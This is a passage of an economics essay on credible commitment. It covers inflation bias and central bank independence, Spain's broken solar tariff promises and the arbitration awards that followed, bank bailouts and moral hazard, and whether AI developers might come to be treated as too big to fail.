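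With *w* = 1 and *k* = 2, the bias is 2 points. In a year without a shock, the possible results are:

| Policy | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank surprises people who expect zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A rule holds the bank to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Discretion | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Barro and Gordon rank the three in the same order. The surprise is best for everyone, but it works only while people are fooled. Once they expect it, they raise *x* until inflation is so high that the bank no longer wants to increase it.

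### When a rigid rule does more harm than good

Shocks change the comparison between discretion and a rule. Suppose a shock would cut output by 4 points. Under discretion, the bank lets inflation rise from 2 to 4 percent that year, and output falls by only 2 points. Under a rule of zero inflation, output falls by the full 4 points.

If the shocks have variance *σ*² (the average of their squares), the average loss is *w*(*k*² + *σ*²) under the rule and *w*(1 + *w*)*k*² + *wσ*²/(1 + *w*) under discretion. The rule saves *w*²*k*² by removing the inflation bias, but costs an extra *w*²*σ*²/(1 + *w*) because the bank no longer cushions shocks. It is better only if

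*σ*² < (1 + *w*)*k*²

With *w* = 1 and *k* = 2, the threshold is 8, which corresponds to a typical shock of about 2.8 points.

| Variance of shocks | Loss under a zero-inflation rule | Loss under discretion | Loss under an ideal flexible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 18 | 22 | 17 | 13 |

Under the ideal rule, inflation averages zero, but the central bank responds to each shock as much as it would with discretion. This rule always performs better than the alternatives, but it is hard to enforce because outsiders often cannot tell whether the bank is responding to a real shock or making an excuse.

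The case for a rigid rule depends heavily on temptation. If *k* falls from 2 to 1, the threshold falls from 8 to 2, and if *k* is zero, a rigid rule can never beat discretion. Oddly, a bank that cares more about output gains more from a rigid rule, because a higher *w* increases the bias faster than the benefit of cushioning shocks. Critics of rigid AI safety rules also worry about shocks when they argue that such rules become outdated.

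In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, McCallum (1995) argues that a bank without a binding rule need not produce the bias. A bank that understands the problem can stop aiming for output it will not get and still respond to recessions. In the model, it would behave as if *k* were zero. That may describe many modern central bankers fairly well, but it works only if the bank restrains itself every year and the public believes that it will.

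### Between a rule and discretion

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested appointing a central banker who cares less about output than the public does, and letting that person set policy without interference. If society's weight on output is 1 and the banker's is 0.4, average inflation falls from 2 to 0.8, and the banker still cushions shocks, though less than the public would like. When the variance of the shocks is 8, the rigid rule and discretion both give society a loss of 12, while this banker reduces it to about 9.4. A banker who gave output no weight would behave exactly like the rigid rule, so an appointee can care too little about output.

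In 1995 the economist Carl Walsh proposed a performance contract under which the government charges the central banker a fixed amount for every point of inflation, for instance by reducing their pay. In this model the right charge is 2*wk*, or 4 per point. The charge makes inflation less attractive by the same amount whatever the shock, so it removes the bias but leaves the bank's response to shocks unchanged. When the variance is 8, the loss is 8, the same as under the ideal rule. But the government has to know *k* to set the charge, and has to be willing to collect it.

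An escape clause can also do well if large shocks are rare and easy to recognise. Suppose nine years in ten have no shock, and the tenth has one of 10 points in either direction. The variance is 10, so the average loss is 13 under discretion and 14 under a rigid rule. A rule that requires zero inflation in calm years but gives the bank discretion in shock years has an average loss of 9.2, close to the ideal 9. But if the bank decides what counts as an emergency, it gains a little over 2 by declaring one in a calm year, so escape clauses, like threats, need a trigger that outsiders can check.

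Barro and Gordon asked whether reputation could replace formal rules. In their model, if a central bank breaks its promise, people expect the discretionary rate of inflation for one period and then trust the bank again. With the numbers used here and no shocks, surprise inflation makes the bank better off by 2 this year and worse off by 4 next year. The bank will keep inflation at zero if it values next year at least half as much as this one.

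Their own version is less encouraging, because it assumes that the benefit of surprise inflation grows in proportion to the surprise. The gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation then equals the later loss before discounting, so a bank that discounts the future at all would break it. If the bank values next year at a fraction *q* of this year, the lowest inflation rate it can promise and deliver is (1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*) of the discretionary rate, or about 5% of that rate when *q* is 0.9 and a third when *q* is 0.5. A government facing an election soon may have a low *q*, which is one reason to give the decision to someone with a longer term in office.

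### New Zealand's contract with its central banker

New Zealand adopted an inflation target before economists had worked out the theory of inflation-target contracts. Works in Progress' *How one Kiwi tamed inflation* (2025) traces the practice to an offhand public comment by the finance minister, Roger Douglas, in the 1980s. Parliament then passed the Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989, which made stable prices the central bank's main goal and required the finance minister and the governor to sign a public agreement setting a numerical target.

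*Legislating for independence*, an article in the government encyclopedia Te Ara, explains that under the Act a governor who missed the target could be dismissed. The minister could no longer press the bank privately for lower interest rates before an election. The government could still override the agreement in extreme circumstances, but only openly. Te Ara calls this "Muldoon-proofing", after Robert Muldoon, who had been both prime minister and finance minister until 1984.

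Don Brash, who became governor in 1988, recalls in *Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation* being told to bring inflation to between zero and 2%. The government changed in 1990, and ministers soon replaced the first agreement with one that gave the bank until the end of 1993, a year longer, to reach the target. The New Zealand Gazette's *Government Appointments and Policy Agreement* (1991) made the change public. Inflation was within the target range by the end of 1991. Unemployment also rose above 10%, although a world recession and the government's other reforms contributed. In the simple model, by contrast, a fully believed promise of lower inflation does not reduce output.

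When inflation rose above 2% in the mid-1990s, the government did not dismiss Brash, and after the 1996 election a new coalition widened the target band to between zero and 3%. Dismissal was probably never as automatic as the fine in Walsh's contract. This discretion may have been sensible, since a small miss can result from bad luck, but it also let politicians relax the target when it became inconvenient.

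Brash considered it an advantage that New Zealand's single-chamber parliament let the cabinet push decisions through quickly, but parliament could also undo them quickly. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* therefore did more to make changes visible than to prevent them. Parliament added an employment objective alongside price stability from April 2019, replaced the Act in 2022, and removed the employment objective in 2023.

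### Whether independence lowers inflation

The best-known evidence for delegation comes from a 1993 study by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, who compared 16 industrial countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. They found no matching difference in growth or unemployment.

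This fits the prediction that removing the inflation bias does not reduce output on average. But growth was no more erratic in countries with independent central banks, which fits less well with the idea that a conservative central banker does less to offset shocks. Perhaps those banks were more flexible than Rogoff's model assumes, or perhaps something other than independence kept inflation low.

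A country whose voters dislike inflation may both create an independent central bank and elect governments that keep inflation down. Germans, for example, remembered the hyperinflation of 1923. The political economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that independence lasts only where a powerful group, such as the financial sector, wants low inflation. In *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* (Mercatus Center, 2016), Thomas Cargill similarly finds that legal independence predicts results poorly and suggests that the priority a society gives to stable prices may matter more. Japan's central bank had little legal independence before 1998, yet inflation there was low from the late 1970s.

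Central bank independence is hard to measure. Researchers usually score it by reading the laws that govern the bank, but a bank with strong legal protection can still do what the president wants. Researchers also have no consistent definition of independence, as the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* notes. Some look at how well the law insulates the bank's board from politics, others at whether the bank can refuse to finance the government's budget deficit.

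Changes within a country are more informative, because the public's dislike of inflation rarely changes suddenly. When the British government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, bond prices showed that investors quickly lowered their forecasts of long-run inflation. This suggests that delegation has some effect of its own, although the comparison between countries probably exaggerates that effect.

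### Who guarantees the delegation?

McCallum's second objection is that contracts between governments and their central banks "merely relocate" the temptation to inflate. Under Walsh's contract, people expect zero inflation and the banker delivers it, for a loss of 4 in a year without a shock. If the government quietly waived the charge, the bank would create surprise inflation and the loss would fall to 2. The government wanted that surprise in the first place, so it has little reason to enforce the contract. The same question of enforcement arises whenever someone delegates power in order to bind themselves, including when the power goes to the trustees of an AI company.

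A government can lose more by undoing a delegation than it would gain from surprise inflation. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) argue that political institutions can slow such a change, reduce the gains from it or block it altogether, and give the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. Its independence rests on a treaty that can be amended only if all the member states agree. Ainowaihi and Levine accept in *Independent but Accountable* that the parties to a Walsh contract may want to renegotiate it, but point out that the public can easily see them do so. A visible breach damages the government's reputation, whereas a quiet change in interest rates might not. If these arguments are right, delegation can reduce the problem even though McCallum is correct that it also moves it.

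Turkey shows how little the law can protect a central bank when a president can easily replace its governor. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed governors in July 2019, November 2020 and March 2021. Naci Ağbal, the governor dismissed in March 2021, had raised the main interest rate to 19% two days earlier. His successor cut it to 14% by the end of 2021, and official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Energy prices and the global rise in inflation explain part of this, but few countries had inflation close to Turkey's. After the 2023 election Erdoğan appointed new officials, who eventually raised the interest rate to 50%.

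In the United States, the same conflict has so far gone differently. President Donald Trump has repeatedly demanded lower rates from the Federal Reserve, and in August 2025 he tried to fire one of its governors, Lisa Cook, after accusing her of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Rugaber (2026) reports in *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* that the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 on June 29, 2026 that a president cannot remove Fed governors without cause. On the same day, the court ended this protection for the heads of other agencies. Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, told Rugaber that ending it for the others weakened the Fed's position because the Fed now stands alone.

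Trump could still choose new officials as posts came open. His nominee Kevin Warsh became chair in May 2026, but the Fed raised rates in September instead of making the cuts Trump wanted. *Trump rips 'hostile' Fed board after interest rate hike but defends Warsh* (Carter, 2026) describes how the president blamed the board but not Warsh. By early December inflation had worsened and was still above the Fed's 2% target. *Trump reportedly emails Federal Reserve governors directly* (ABC News, 2026) says that he wrote to the governors to argue for lower rates just before a December 9 meeting, where most observers expected a second rise, to about 4.1%.

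This is evidence against the strongest reading of McCallum, because a president who openly wanted lower rates could not get them. But the protection depends on a one-vote majority and on what the courts will accept as cause, which the Supreme Court left vague. The White House has set up a committee to consider Cook's removal and moved the hearing from November 5 to December 14, according to EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026). Her lawyer objects to the committee's membership and says she will not attend under the current rules. If the courts accept a weak accusation as cause, future presidents will be able to remove governors who refuse to cut rates, even though the law will still forbid it.

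## Spain's solar tariffs: a regulator's promise to the firms it regulates

A state that wants private investors to build power plants has to convince them that it will not take advantage of them later, whereas the regulator in the closure game had to convince a firm that it would be harsh. Investors can refuse to build, but they cannot move a finished plant, so a state that sets the price of the plant's electricity can then pay much less than it promised. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

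### What distrust costs

Suppose a solar plant costs 100 to build and the state promises payments worth 120 over its life, net of running costs. Once the plant is built, the owner cannot recover the 100. If the state then cuts the payments to 40, the owner still runs the plant, because shutting it down would bring in nothing.

Investors who think the state will keep its promise with probability *p* expect to receive 120*p* + 40(1 − *p*), or 40 + 80*p*. That covers the cost of 100 only if *p* is at least 75%. If they trust the state less, it has to promise more. The smallest promise that covers the cost, *X*, satisfies *pX* + 40(1 − *p*) = 100, so *X* = 40 + 60/*p*.

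| Chance that the state keeps its promise | Payment it must promise | What it saves by cutting to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 60 |
| 75% | 120 | 80 |
| 50% | 160 | 120 |
| 25% | 280 | 240 |

The less investors trust the government, the more it has to promise them, and a larger promise is more tempting to break, which reduces trust further. Investors receive 100 on average in every row, so the higher promise does not make them richer overall. But a government that always meant to keep its word loses, because it pays the full 160 when investors think it is only 50% likely to do so. If the plant is worth 150 to the public, such a government cannot promise enough to attract investors without overpaying once trust falls below about 55%.

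A penalty of more than 80 for cutting the payments would make the promise of 120 credible. If investors were certain the penalty would apply to any cut, the state could promise only 100 and come out 50 ahead, so it gains from being bound.

Concern for its reputation can also make a state keep its promise while it still wants more solar plants. Once a state has more plants than it needs, it has much less to lose by cheating their owners. Spain was in that position by 2010.

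### The promise of 2007 and the rush to build

Spain's cabinet made its promise in a royal decree, *Real Decreto 661/2007, de 25 de mayo* (BOE, 2007). The preamble presents renewable energy as a way to depend less on foreign energy and protect the environment. For 25 years, the owner of a small solar plant could sell each kilowatt-hour for about 44 euro cents, roughly ten times the wholesale price at the time. The government would review the tariffs in 2010 and every four years after that, but the decree exempted plants already in service from the new rates.

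The producers' association, APPA, was pleased with the decree and thought it provided enough stability to meet the official targets for 2020, given political will and effort from everyone involved, according to Construible's *APPA valora la nueva regulación de las energías renovables* (2007).

The government had planned for 400 megawatts of solar panels by 2010. According to the energy regulator, the CNMC, developers had reached 85% of the solar target by August 2007, three months after the decree. The government then announced that it would keep the tariff for plants that completed their registration before September 30, 2008. That gave developers a year to rush, and by the end of 2008 Spain had more than 3,000 megawatts. In September 2008 the cabinet approved a lower tariff, admitting in the preamble (BOE 2008) that growth was far above what it had expected. The lower tariff broke no promise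 because it applied only to plants that had missed the deadline.

In late 2010 the government began cutting payments to existing plants by limiting the hours per year for which a solar plant could collect the tariff. In 2012 parliament added a 7% tax on the revenue of all power producers. In early 2013 the government linked the tariffs to a lower measure of inflation, and that July it repealed the 2007 decree, as the BOE records. The replacement, completed in June 2014, is designed to give the owner of a standard plant a pre-tax return of about 7.4% over the plant's life. Because the calculation includes past earnings, owners who earned high returns under the old tariff now receive less.

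### Which institutions make such promises hold

Telephone companies face the same problem as solar investors, since they cannot take their cables elsewhere if a regulator holds prices down. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared telecommunications in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. It found that privatized companies could perform well under very different regulatory procedures, as long as something restrained arbitrary action by officials. According to *The Institutions of Regulation*, the details of a pricing rule matter only once such restraints are in place, so a generous tariff is worth little if a minister can cancel it.

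Levy and Spiller look for three restraints: limits on what the regulator may decide, limits on changing those limits, and courts that will enforce both. The best legal form for these restraints depends on the country's political system. Where a president and a legislature check each other, a detailed statute can be hard to change. Chile, for example, wrote its method of setting telephone prices into law. In a parliamentary system, a cabinet with a majority can rewrite a statute quickly. A licence with the status of a contract is safer there, because the government cannot simply vote to change it and the company can take a breach to court.

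After independence, Jamaica replaced a contract-like licence with a commission that had wide discretion over prices. The commission kept prices low, investment suffered, and the state eventually took over the company. In the late 1980s a new licence guaranteed investors a return of at least 17.5% on their equity, and investment recovered. Five countries are too few to isolate the effect of institutions, but this comparison within one country is stronger evidence.

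Britain shows that the protection need not be constitutional. Investment in its telephone network jumped after privatization. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) attributes the state's credibility to the courts' tradition of upholding contracts. Several weaker safeguards reinforce that tradition.

The tariff for Spain's solar investors rested on a decree that the cabinet could replace by itself, and no plant had its own contract with the state. Spain's Supreme Court and Constitutional Court upheld cuts to the tariff, reasoning that electricity law entitled producers to a reasonable return, not to a particular tariff. Britain has since chosen a firmer arrangement, in which owners of new wind and solar plants sign private contracts with a state-owned company, so a later cabinet cannot cut the price by decree.

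### Arbitration as a substitute for the courts

Foreign investors had another protection because Spain had joined the Energy Charter Treaty, which obliges its members to treat each other's energy investors fairly and lets those investors take a state to international arbitration. Schelling noted that corporations benefit from the right to be sued, and a state that joins such a treaty gains a similar benefit. Spain left in April 2025, but the treaty protects existing investments for another 20 years. Spanish owners, including thousands of households with savings in small plants, could not bring claims under it.

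Suppose a tribunal would restore the lost 80 and the investor has a chance *c* of collecting it. After a cut, the investor can expect 40 + 80*c*, ignoring delay and legal fees. The condition for building becomes *p* + (1 − *p*)*c* ≥ 0.75. Investors who see a 50% chance that the government will keep its promise will build for the original 120 if they also have a 50% chance of collecting. The treaty can therefore attract investment even if the state still breaks its promise, but only if investors can collect.

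Investors have won awards in nearly thirty cases. Most of these cases went through ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre. Its member states must treat its awards like final judgments of their own courts, but they may still protect a foreign state's property, such as its embassies, from seizure.

The case of Eurus, a wind investor owned by Toyota, shows how long enforcing an award takes. A tribunal awarded Eurus €106.2 million. Spain applied to annul the award and lost in July 2025, so Eurus went to court in Washington, where it won in September 2026. Europa Press' *Estados Unidos.- La Justicia de EE.UU. condena a España al pago* (2026) reports that this was the ninth such American judgment, bringing the total to €836.6 million. Four more followed within days and raised the total to about €935 million, according to Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU por el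 conflicto* (2026).

By late 2026 Spain had paid only one award over the cuts. JGC, a Japanese company whose case began in 2015, had won €23.5 million. In June 2025 Spain paid about €32 million, including interest, to Blasket, an American fund that had acquired JGC's rights. Blasket's lawyers, Gibson Dunn (2025), attribute the payment to a worldwide search for Spanish assets. Sánchez de la Cruz (2026) reports in *La UE tumba la excusa de Sánchez para seguir impagando los laudos* that the unpaid bill, with interest and legal costs, stood at €2,367 million in November 2026. Investors had therefore collected a little over 1% of what Spain owed them.

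Spain argues that European law forbids it to pay. The European Commission treats compensation for the lost tariffs as a possible new subsidy that would need its approval, and has made this argument in an American court (Euronews, *EU Commission to defend Spain in €106m US energy lawsuit*, 2026). It is also investigating the payment to JGC (Sánchez de la Cruz, *Bruselas investiga el único pago que ha hecho España por los laudos*, 2026). In 2021, the EU's top court ruled that the treaty's arbitration clause does not cover disputes between an EU investor and an EU state.

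Creditors have therefore done better outside the EU than inside it. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court refused to hear Spain's appeal, leaving in force a ruling for the creditors (Bolsamania, *EEUU rechaza el recurso de España y despeja el camino*, 2026). Spain also lost in Singapore in October, but that month a Belgian court released about €75 million in air-traffic fees that Blasket had frozen (Ponce de León, *La justicia belga da la razón a España por el impago*, 2026). The creditors have identified 400 other assets they might seize (Morcillo, *Los acreedores de España por las renovables se preparan para cobrar*, 2026).

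Spain's legal argument may not last. On November 19, 2026, Athanasios Rantos, an adviser to the EU's top court, concluded in a Romanian case that compensation for harm done by a state is not a subsidy. The court does not have to follow his opinion, and its 2021 ruling is a separate obstacle for creditors. Still, the share they collect could rise well above 1%.

Even paying the arbitration awards in full might not have deterred the Spanish government. Its July 2013 reform aimed to close a gap of about €4.5 billion a year, and electricity companies, including renewable producers, were to contribute €2.7 billion of that. The total still unpaid in awards is less than one year of the companies' contribution. Most owners had no access to arbitration, so the treaty exposed Spain to claims over only part of what it had promised.

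### Spain's defence and the investors' answer

The Spanish government says it had to act. For years it had set electricity bills too low to cover the costs of the system, including the subsidies for renewable energy. The shortfall, called the tariff deficit, became a debt to the power companies that consumers would have to repay later. By 2013 this debt had passed €25 billion, while Spain was in a deep recession and demand for electricity was falling.

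The government also regarded the 2007 tariff as a mistake. Solar panels became much cheaper, so later plants earned more than anyone had intended. In the government's view, the law had promised only a reasonable return, and a careful investor would have known that the tariff could change.

Investors reply that the government itself set the tariff and kept electricity bills low. The deficit also began before the solar boom. By autumn 2007 officials knew that the target was nearly met, yet they kept the tariff open for another year. Investors had relied on the exemption for existing plants, which would have been pointless if the government could apply new rates to those plants whenever it wanted.

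The investors have the better argument about the rush to build, because the government had the figures and could have closed the scheme sooner, but the government has the stronger case on returns. Tribunals have been divided. In 2016, one rejected a claim over the 2010 cuts, while many later tribunals found that Spain went too far when it completely replaced the system in 2013 and 2014. Several of those tribunals compensated investors only for the gap between their earnings and a reasonable return, so a state that loses may still owe much less than it promised.

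### When the promise itself is a mistake

A commitment device that protects investors from an opportunistic government also protects them from a government that is correcting a mistake. Suppose the state wants four plants worth 150 each, but its tariff attracts thirty, and the other 26 are worth only 50 each. If it has to pay every plant 120, it gains 30 on each of the first four and loses 70 on each of the rest, for a total loss of 1,700. Cutting every payment to 40 would turn that loss into a gain of 700. But investors wouldn't have built any of the thirty plants if they had expected the cut.

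Cutting payments only as far as a reasonable return can still leave investors with a loss, because earnings from the successful plants have to cover the losses on those that fail. If plants cost an average of 100 and one in five earns nothing, the other four must each earn 125 for investors to break even. If the state later limits those four to 100 each, investors get back an average of 80 per plant.

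Central banks face the same conflict between credibility and the freedom to respond to shocks. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications* describes this conflict as a feature of all utility regulation. The World Bank study of the five countries suggests that some countries can give their regulators considerable discretion because other institutions limit how they use it. A country without such institutions needs stricter rules, which also make its mistakes harder to correct.

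The government could have avoided much of the damage in Spain by limiting from the start how much solar capacity could qualify for the tariff. In the example, a promise that covered only the first four plants would have brought the state a gain of 120 without the state breaking its promise to anyone. Such a limit is also easier to check than a clause allowing cuts whenever the system becomes "unsustainable". The September 2008 decree did set quotas for new solar plants, with a tariff that fell as developers filled them, but most of the 3,000 megawatts had already qualified for the old tariff.

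## Bank rescues: a threat that governments fail to carry out

Spain paid investors less than it had promised. With failing banks, governments tend to do the opposite and pay for rescues they had ruled out. A bank funds long-term loans with deposits and other short-term debt, so it can run out of cash if many lenders want their money back at once. Its failure can spread to other banks and to businesses that need credit. Once a large bank is about to fail, rescuing it is often cheaper than letting it collapse, so a government's threat to refuse is no more credible than the regulator's threat in the closure game.

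Banks and their lenders know this. Both take more risk if they expect the public to bear part of the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard.

### Why banks take the same risks

*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) argues that the prospect of a rescue also encourages banks to take the same risks as each other. In the paper's basic model, the central bank rescues banks by making credit cheap. It cannot limit cheap credit to the banks in trouble, so it also finances bad projects elsewhere. That part of the cost is the same however many banks need help, so a rescue is worthwhile only when many do.

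Suppose there are five banks. A rescue costs the state 10 however many banks are in trouble, and each failure costs the economy 4. The state will let one or two banks fail, because that costs only 4 or 8. Three failures would cost 12, so it would rescue the three banks.

A careful bank earns 1 every year. A bank that gambles earns 1.5 in four years out of five, but in the fifth a crisis hits all the gambling banks at once. Each bank's owners then lose 3 if the state refuses to help and break even if it rescues the bank.

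| Bank's choice | Average profit per year |
|---|---|
| Careful | 1 |
| Gambles, and the state refuses to help | 0.6 |
| Gambles, and the state rescues | 1.2 |

A bank that gambles alone, or with one other, gets 0.6 on average and would do better to be careful. But if two others are gambling, a third gains by joining them, because the government rescues banks when at least three are in trouble. The last two banks then gain by joining as well. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which every bank is careful and one in which every bank gambles.

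When all five banks gamble, they gain a total of 1 a year, while rescues cost the state an average of 2. If the state could bind itself to refuse rescues, gambling would always bring 0.6, and all five would be careful.

Farhi and Tirole also let the banks in their model choose when they would get into trouble, and found that the banks would all choose the same circumstances. Finance theory normally predicts the opposite, because an investment that holds up when others collapse is especially valuable.

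Breaking up the banks would not help in this model. If each of the five banks split in half and each half's failure cost 2, the state would rescue any six or more that failed together, and all ten would still gain by gambling together. The result changes if a large bank's failure does disproportionate harm. A bank whose failure alone would cost 12 can count on a rescue whatever the others do, which is what people usually mean by "too big to fail".

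Farhi and Tirole's remedy is to limit banks' short-term debt or make them hold more cash. The state gains nothing by rescuing banks that can survive a crisis without help. In the example, the regulator would need to impose either rule on only three of the five banks. The other two could no longer bring the number in trouble up to three, so they would choose to be careful too.

### Devices adopted after 2008

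Since 1991, American law has required the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to deal with failed banks at the lowest cost to its insurance fund. Depositors can therefore lose money above the insured limit, now $250,000. The law has an escape clause, the systemic-risk exception, and the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) lists its conditions. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's must recommend using it. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the president, must then find that the cheapest course would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. The FDIC must recover any loss by charging other banks.

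Congress wrote the exception for failed banks, but officials invoked it five times in 2008 and 2009, never for a bank that the FDIC had taken over. In one case, the FDIC helped guarantee part of a $306 billion pool of Citigroup's assets while the bank stayed open. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the exception to banks that the FDIC has taken over and barred the Fed from designing emergency loans for a single company.

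Other reforms tried to make failure less damaging. Large banks had to write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how the authorities could wind them down. They also had to issue debt that the authorities could turn into shares. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, ordinary debts of 85, convertible debt of 10 and shareholders' funds of 5. If it loses 8, it has 92 to cover debts of 95. Converting the 10 into shares cuts its debts to 85, so the bank is solvent again without public money.

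In the five-bank example, plans and convertible debt would lower the cost of each failure below 4. If it fell to 1.5, even five failures would cost 7.5, and the state would have no reason to pay 10 for a rescue.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. On March 12 they closed Signature Bank and announced that all depositors at both banks would get their money back. Quartz pointed out that the government had not treated either bank as systemically important until that weekend.

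The two banks had about $231 billion in uninsured deposits. The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of protecting them at $16.7 billion, which the FDIC set out to recover from 110 other banks. Officials followed the restriction on helping open banks and gave shareholders and bondholders no protection. But they bypassed the insurance limit, which is meant to give large depositors a reason to monitor their bank.

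Both boards voted unanimously, so the two-thirds requirement did not block the rescue. Such a rule can stop a few officials who are too eager to help, but that weekend everyone on both boards faced the same frightening choice.

The Fed also offered loans to any bank that owned safe bonds, and valued the bonds at face value even if their market price had fallen. This complied with the 2010 ban on tailoring emergency loans to one company. Yet in Farhi and Tirole's model, broad help of this kind encourages banks to take the same risks as each other.

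Making banks pay for rescues does not necessarily remove that attraction. If the five banks in the example split the cost of 10 equally, each pays an average of 0.4 a year. A gambling bank is left with 0.8, but a bank that stays careful while the other four gamble is left with 0.6. All five would be better off if none gambled, but each still earns more by gambling. If only the banks that gambled had to pay, a careful bank would keep 1 and a gambling bank at most 0.8. The FDIC moved partly in this direction by charging only banks with more than $5 billion in uninsured deposits, since they had benefited most from the calm after the rescue.

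The FDIC did follow the least-cost rule in May 2023, when First Republic, a larger bank than Silicon Valley Bank, failed. It sold First Republic to JPMorgan Chase without using the exception.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was one of about thirty banks that regulators considered important to the global financial system. It had a resolution plan and tens of billions of francs in debt that the Swiss authorities could convert into shares. When depositors fled in March 2023, the government instead arranged for UBS to buy it for 3 billion francs. The state guaranteed up to 100 billion francs of central bank loans and agreed to cover up to 9 billion of UBS's losses. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued that this was no time to attempt the first wind-down of a global bank.

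One commitment device partly worked: the Swiss regulator cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds meant to absorb losses. The bonds had a trigger based on the bank's capital falling below a set level, but its reported capital was still well above that level, so the regulator relied on a clause about state support instead. A Swiss court ruled the cancellation unlawful in October 2025, and the regulator appealed. Shareholders, who normally lose their money before bondholders do, received the 3 billion francs that UBS paid.

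The Swiss state ended its guarantees in August 2023 without a loss, and most of the American rescues of 2008 and 2009 cost the FDIC nothing. But even a cheap rescue may be harmful if it makes the government's next threat to refuse one harder to believe.

### What lenders expect

Lenders who expect a rescue will accept a lower interest rate, so large banks' borrowing costs give some idea of how credible a government's threat to refuse one is. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 that these lower borrowing costs were worth up to $70 billion a year to large American banks in 2011–12, and up to $300 billion to those in the euro area. Such estimates vary widely because large banks can also borrow cheaply for other reasons, such as being more diversified.

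The Financial Stability Board (2021), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that measures of moral hazard had since improved and suggested that investors saw the reforms as credible. Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu later found that, for the same risk of insolvency, the largest American banks paid much more to borrow than before 2008 and that investors thought a bailout much less likely.

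These results show that the reforms changed what lenders expected, but not whether governments would refuse to rescue a failing bank. Few banks had gone through the new procedures by 2021, and the Financial Stability Board acknowledged that it had to rely on indirect evidence. In *Twelve years after the financial crisis*, Hellwig (2021) warned of unresolved problems with handling banks that operate in several countries, funding a bank during its resolution, and the politics of the decision, all of which Credit Suisse ran into two years later.

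In March 2023, depositors moved money from smaller American banks to the largest ones. They may have thought these banks were sounder, or believed that the government would never let them fail.

### Discretion in a panic

The usual argument for letting officials decide is that crises are fast and hard to predict, and can cost far more than a rescue. *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that using the exception in 2023 probably helped prevent further instability. The Congressional Research Service is less sure that it was necessary, since other banks might have withstood the withdrawals on their own.

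Suppose, in the five-bank example, that a shock no bank could have prevented endangers all five, even though they were careful. A state with discretion pays 10 to rescue them, while a bound state lets them fail at a cost of 20, so binding loses 10 in each such shock. If the banks would otherwise gamble, binding saves a net 1 a year, because it avoids 2 in rescue costs but forgoes the banks' gain of 1. Binding is therefore worthwhile only if such shocks come less than once every ten years.

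Discretion can also help cause the panic. Farhi and Tirole point to models by Huberto Ennis and Todd Keister in which officials cannot commit in advance to how they will handle a run. Suppose a quarter of depositors need their money now and the rest can wait. If the bank is certain to stop paying once a quarter have withdrawn, the patient depositors know enough will be left for them. But once a run has started, some people still in the queue need their money, so officials with discretion will let the bank keep paying. Patient depositors foresee this and join the queue too.

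A guarantee that everyone believes would also prevent the run, but it would increase moral hazard. A rescue that is only possible may lead to both moral hazard and runs, since banks can count on it enough to take risks while depositors do not trust it enough to keep their money in the bank.

### AI developers as too important to fail or to halt

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested a federal guarantee for the debt that finances AI data centers. She wanted a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). It would have let OpenAI borrow more, and more cheaply, according to Storyboard18. In effect, the government would have committed in advance to rescuing the lenders.

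Friar soon said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want guarantees for its data centers (Tom's Hardware, 2025). David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout and said that if one company failed, others would fill the gap. In *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, Reed Albergotti (2025) similarly saw no parallel with the banks and called failure a key characteristic of Silicon Valley.

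Later that month Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards", then denied that this implied support for a bailout, Asianet Newsable reported. These statements are consistent, but an official who sincerely opposes bailouts and also expects a recession without one would be under great pressure to support it.

By May 2026 Sacks had left the post and was arguing that stopping progress in AI would be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) supports this with figures showing that computing equipment, software and research supplied about three-quarters of economic growth early that year. But those categories include much besides AI, and some of the equipment is imported, which reduces its contribution to American output. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy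 Institute, estimates that even a $10 trillion fall in share prices would cut consumer spending by only about $200 billion, probably not enough to push a healthy economy into recession.

Senator Adam Schiff wants Congress to declare now that it will not rescue AI companies. In *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026), he warns that investors may be counting on a repeat of the 2008 bailouts. But breaking that declaration would carry no penalty, and a later Congress could vote for a rescue anyway, as Congress did in 2008.

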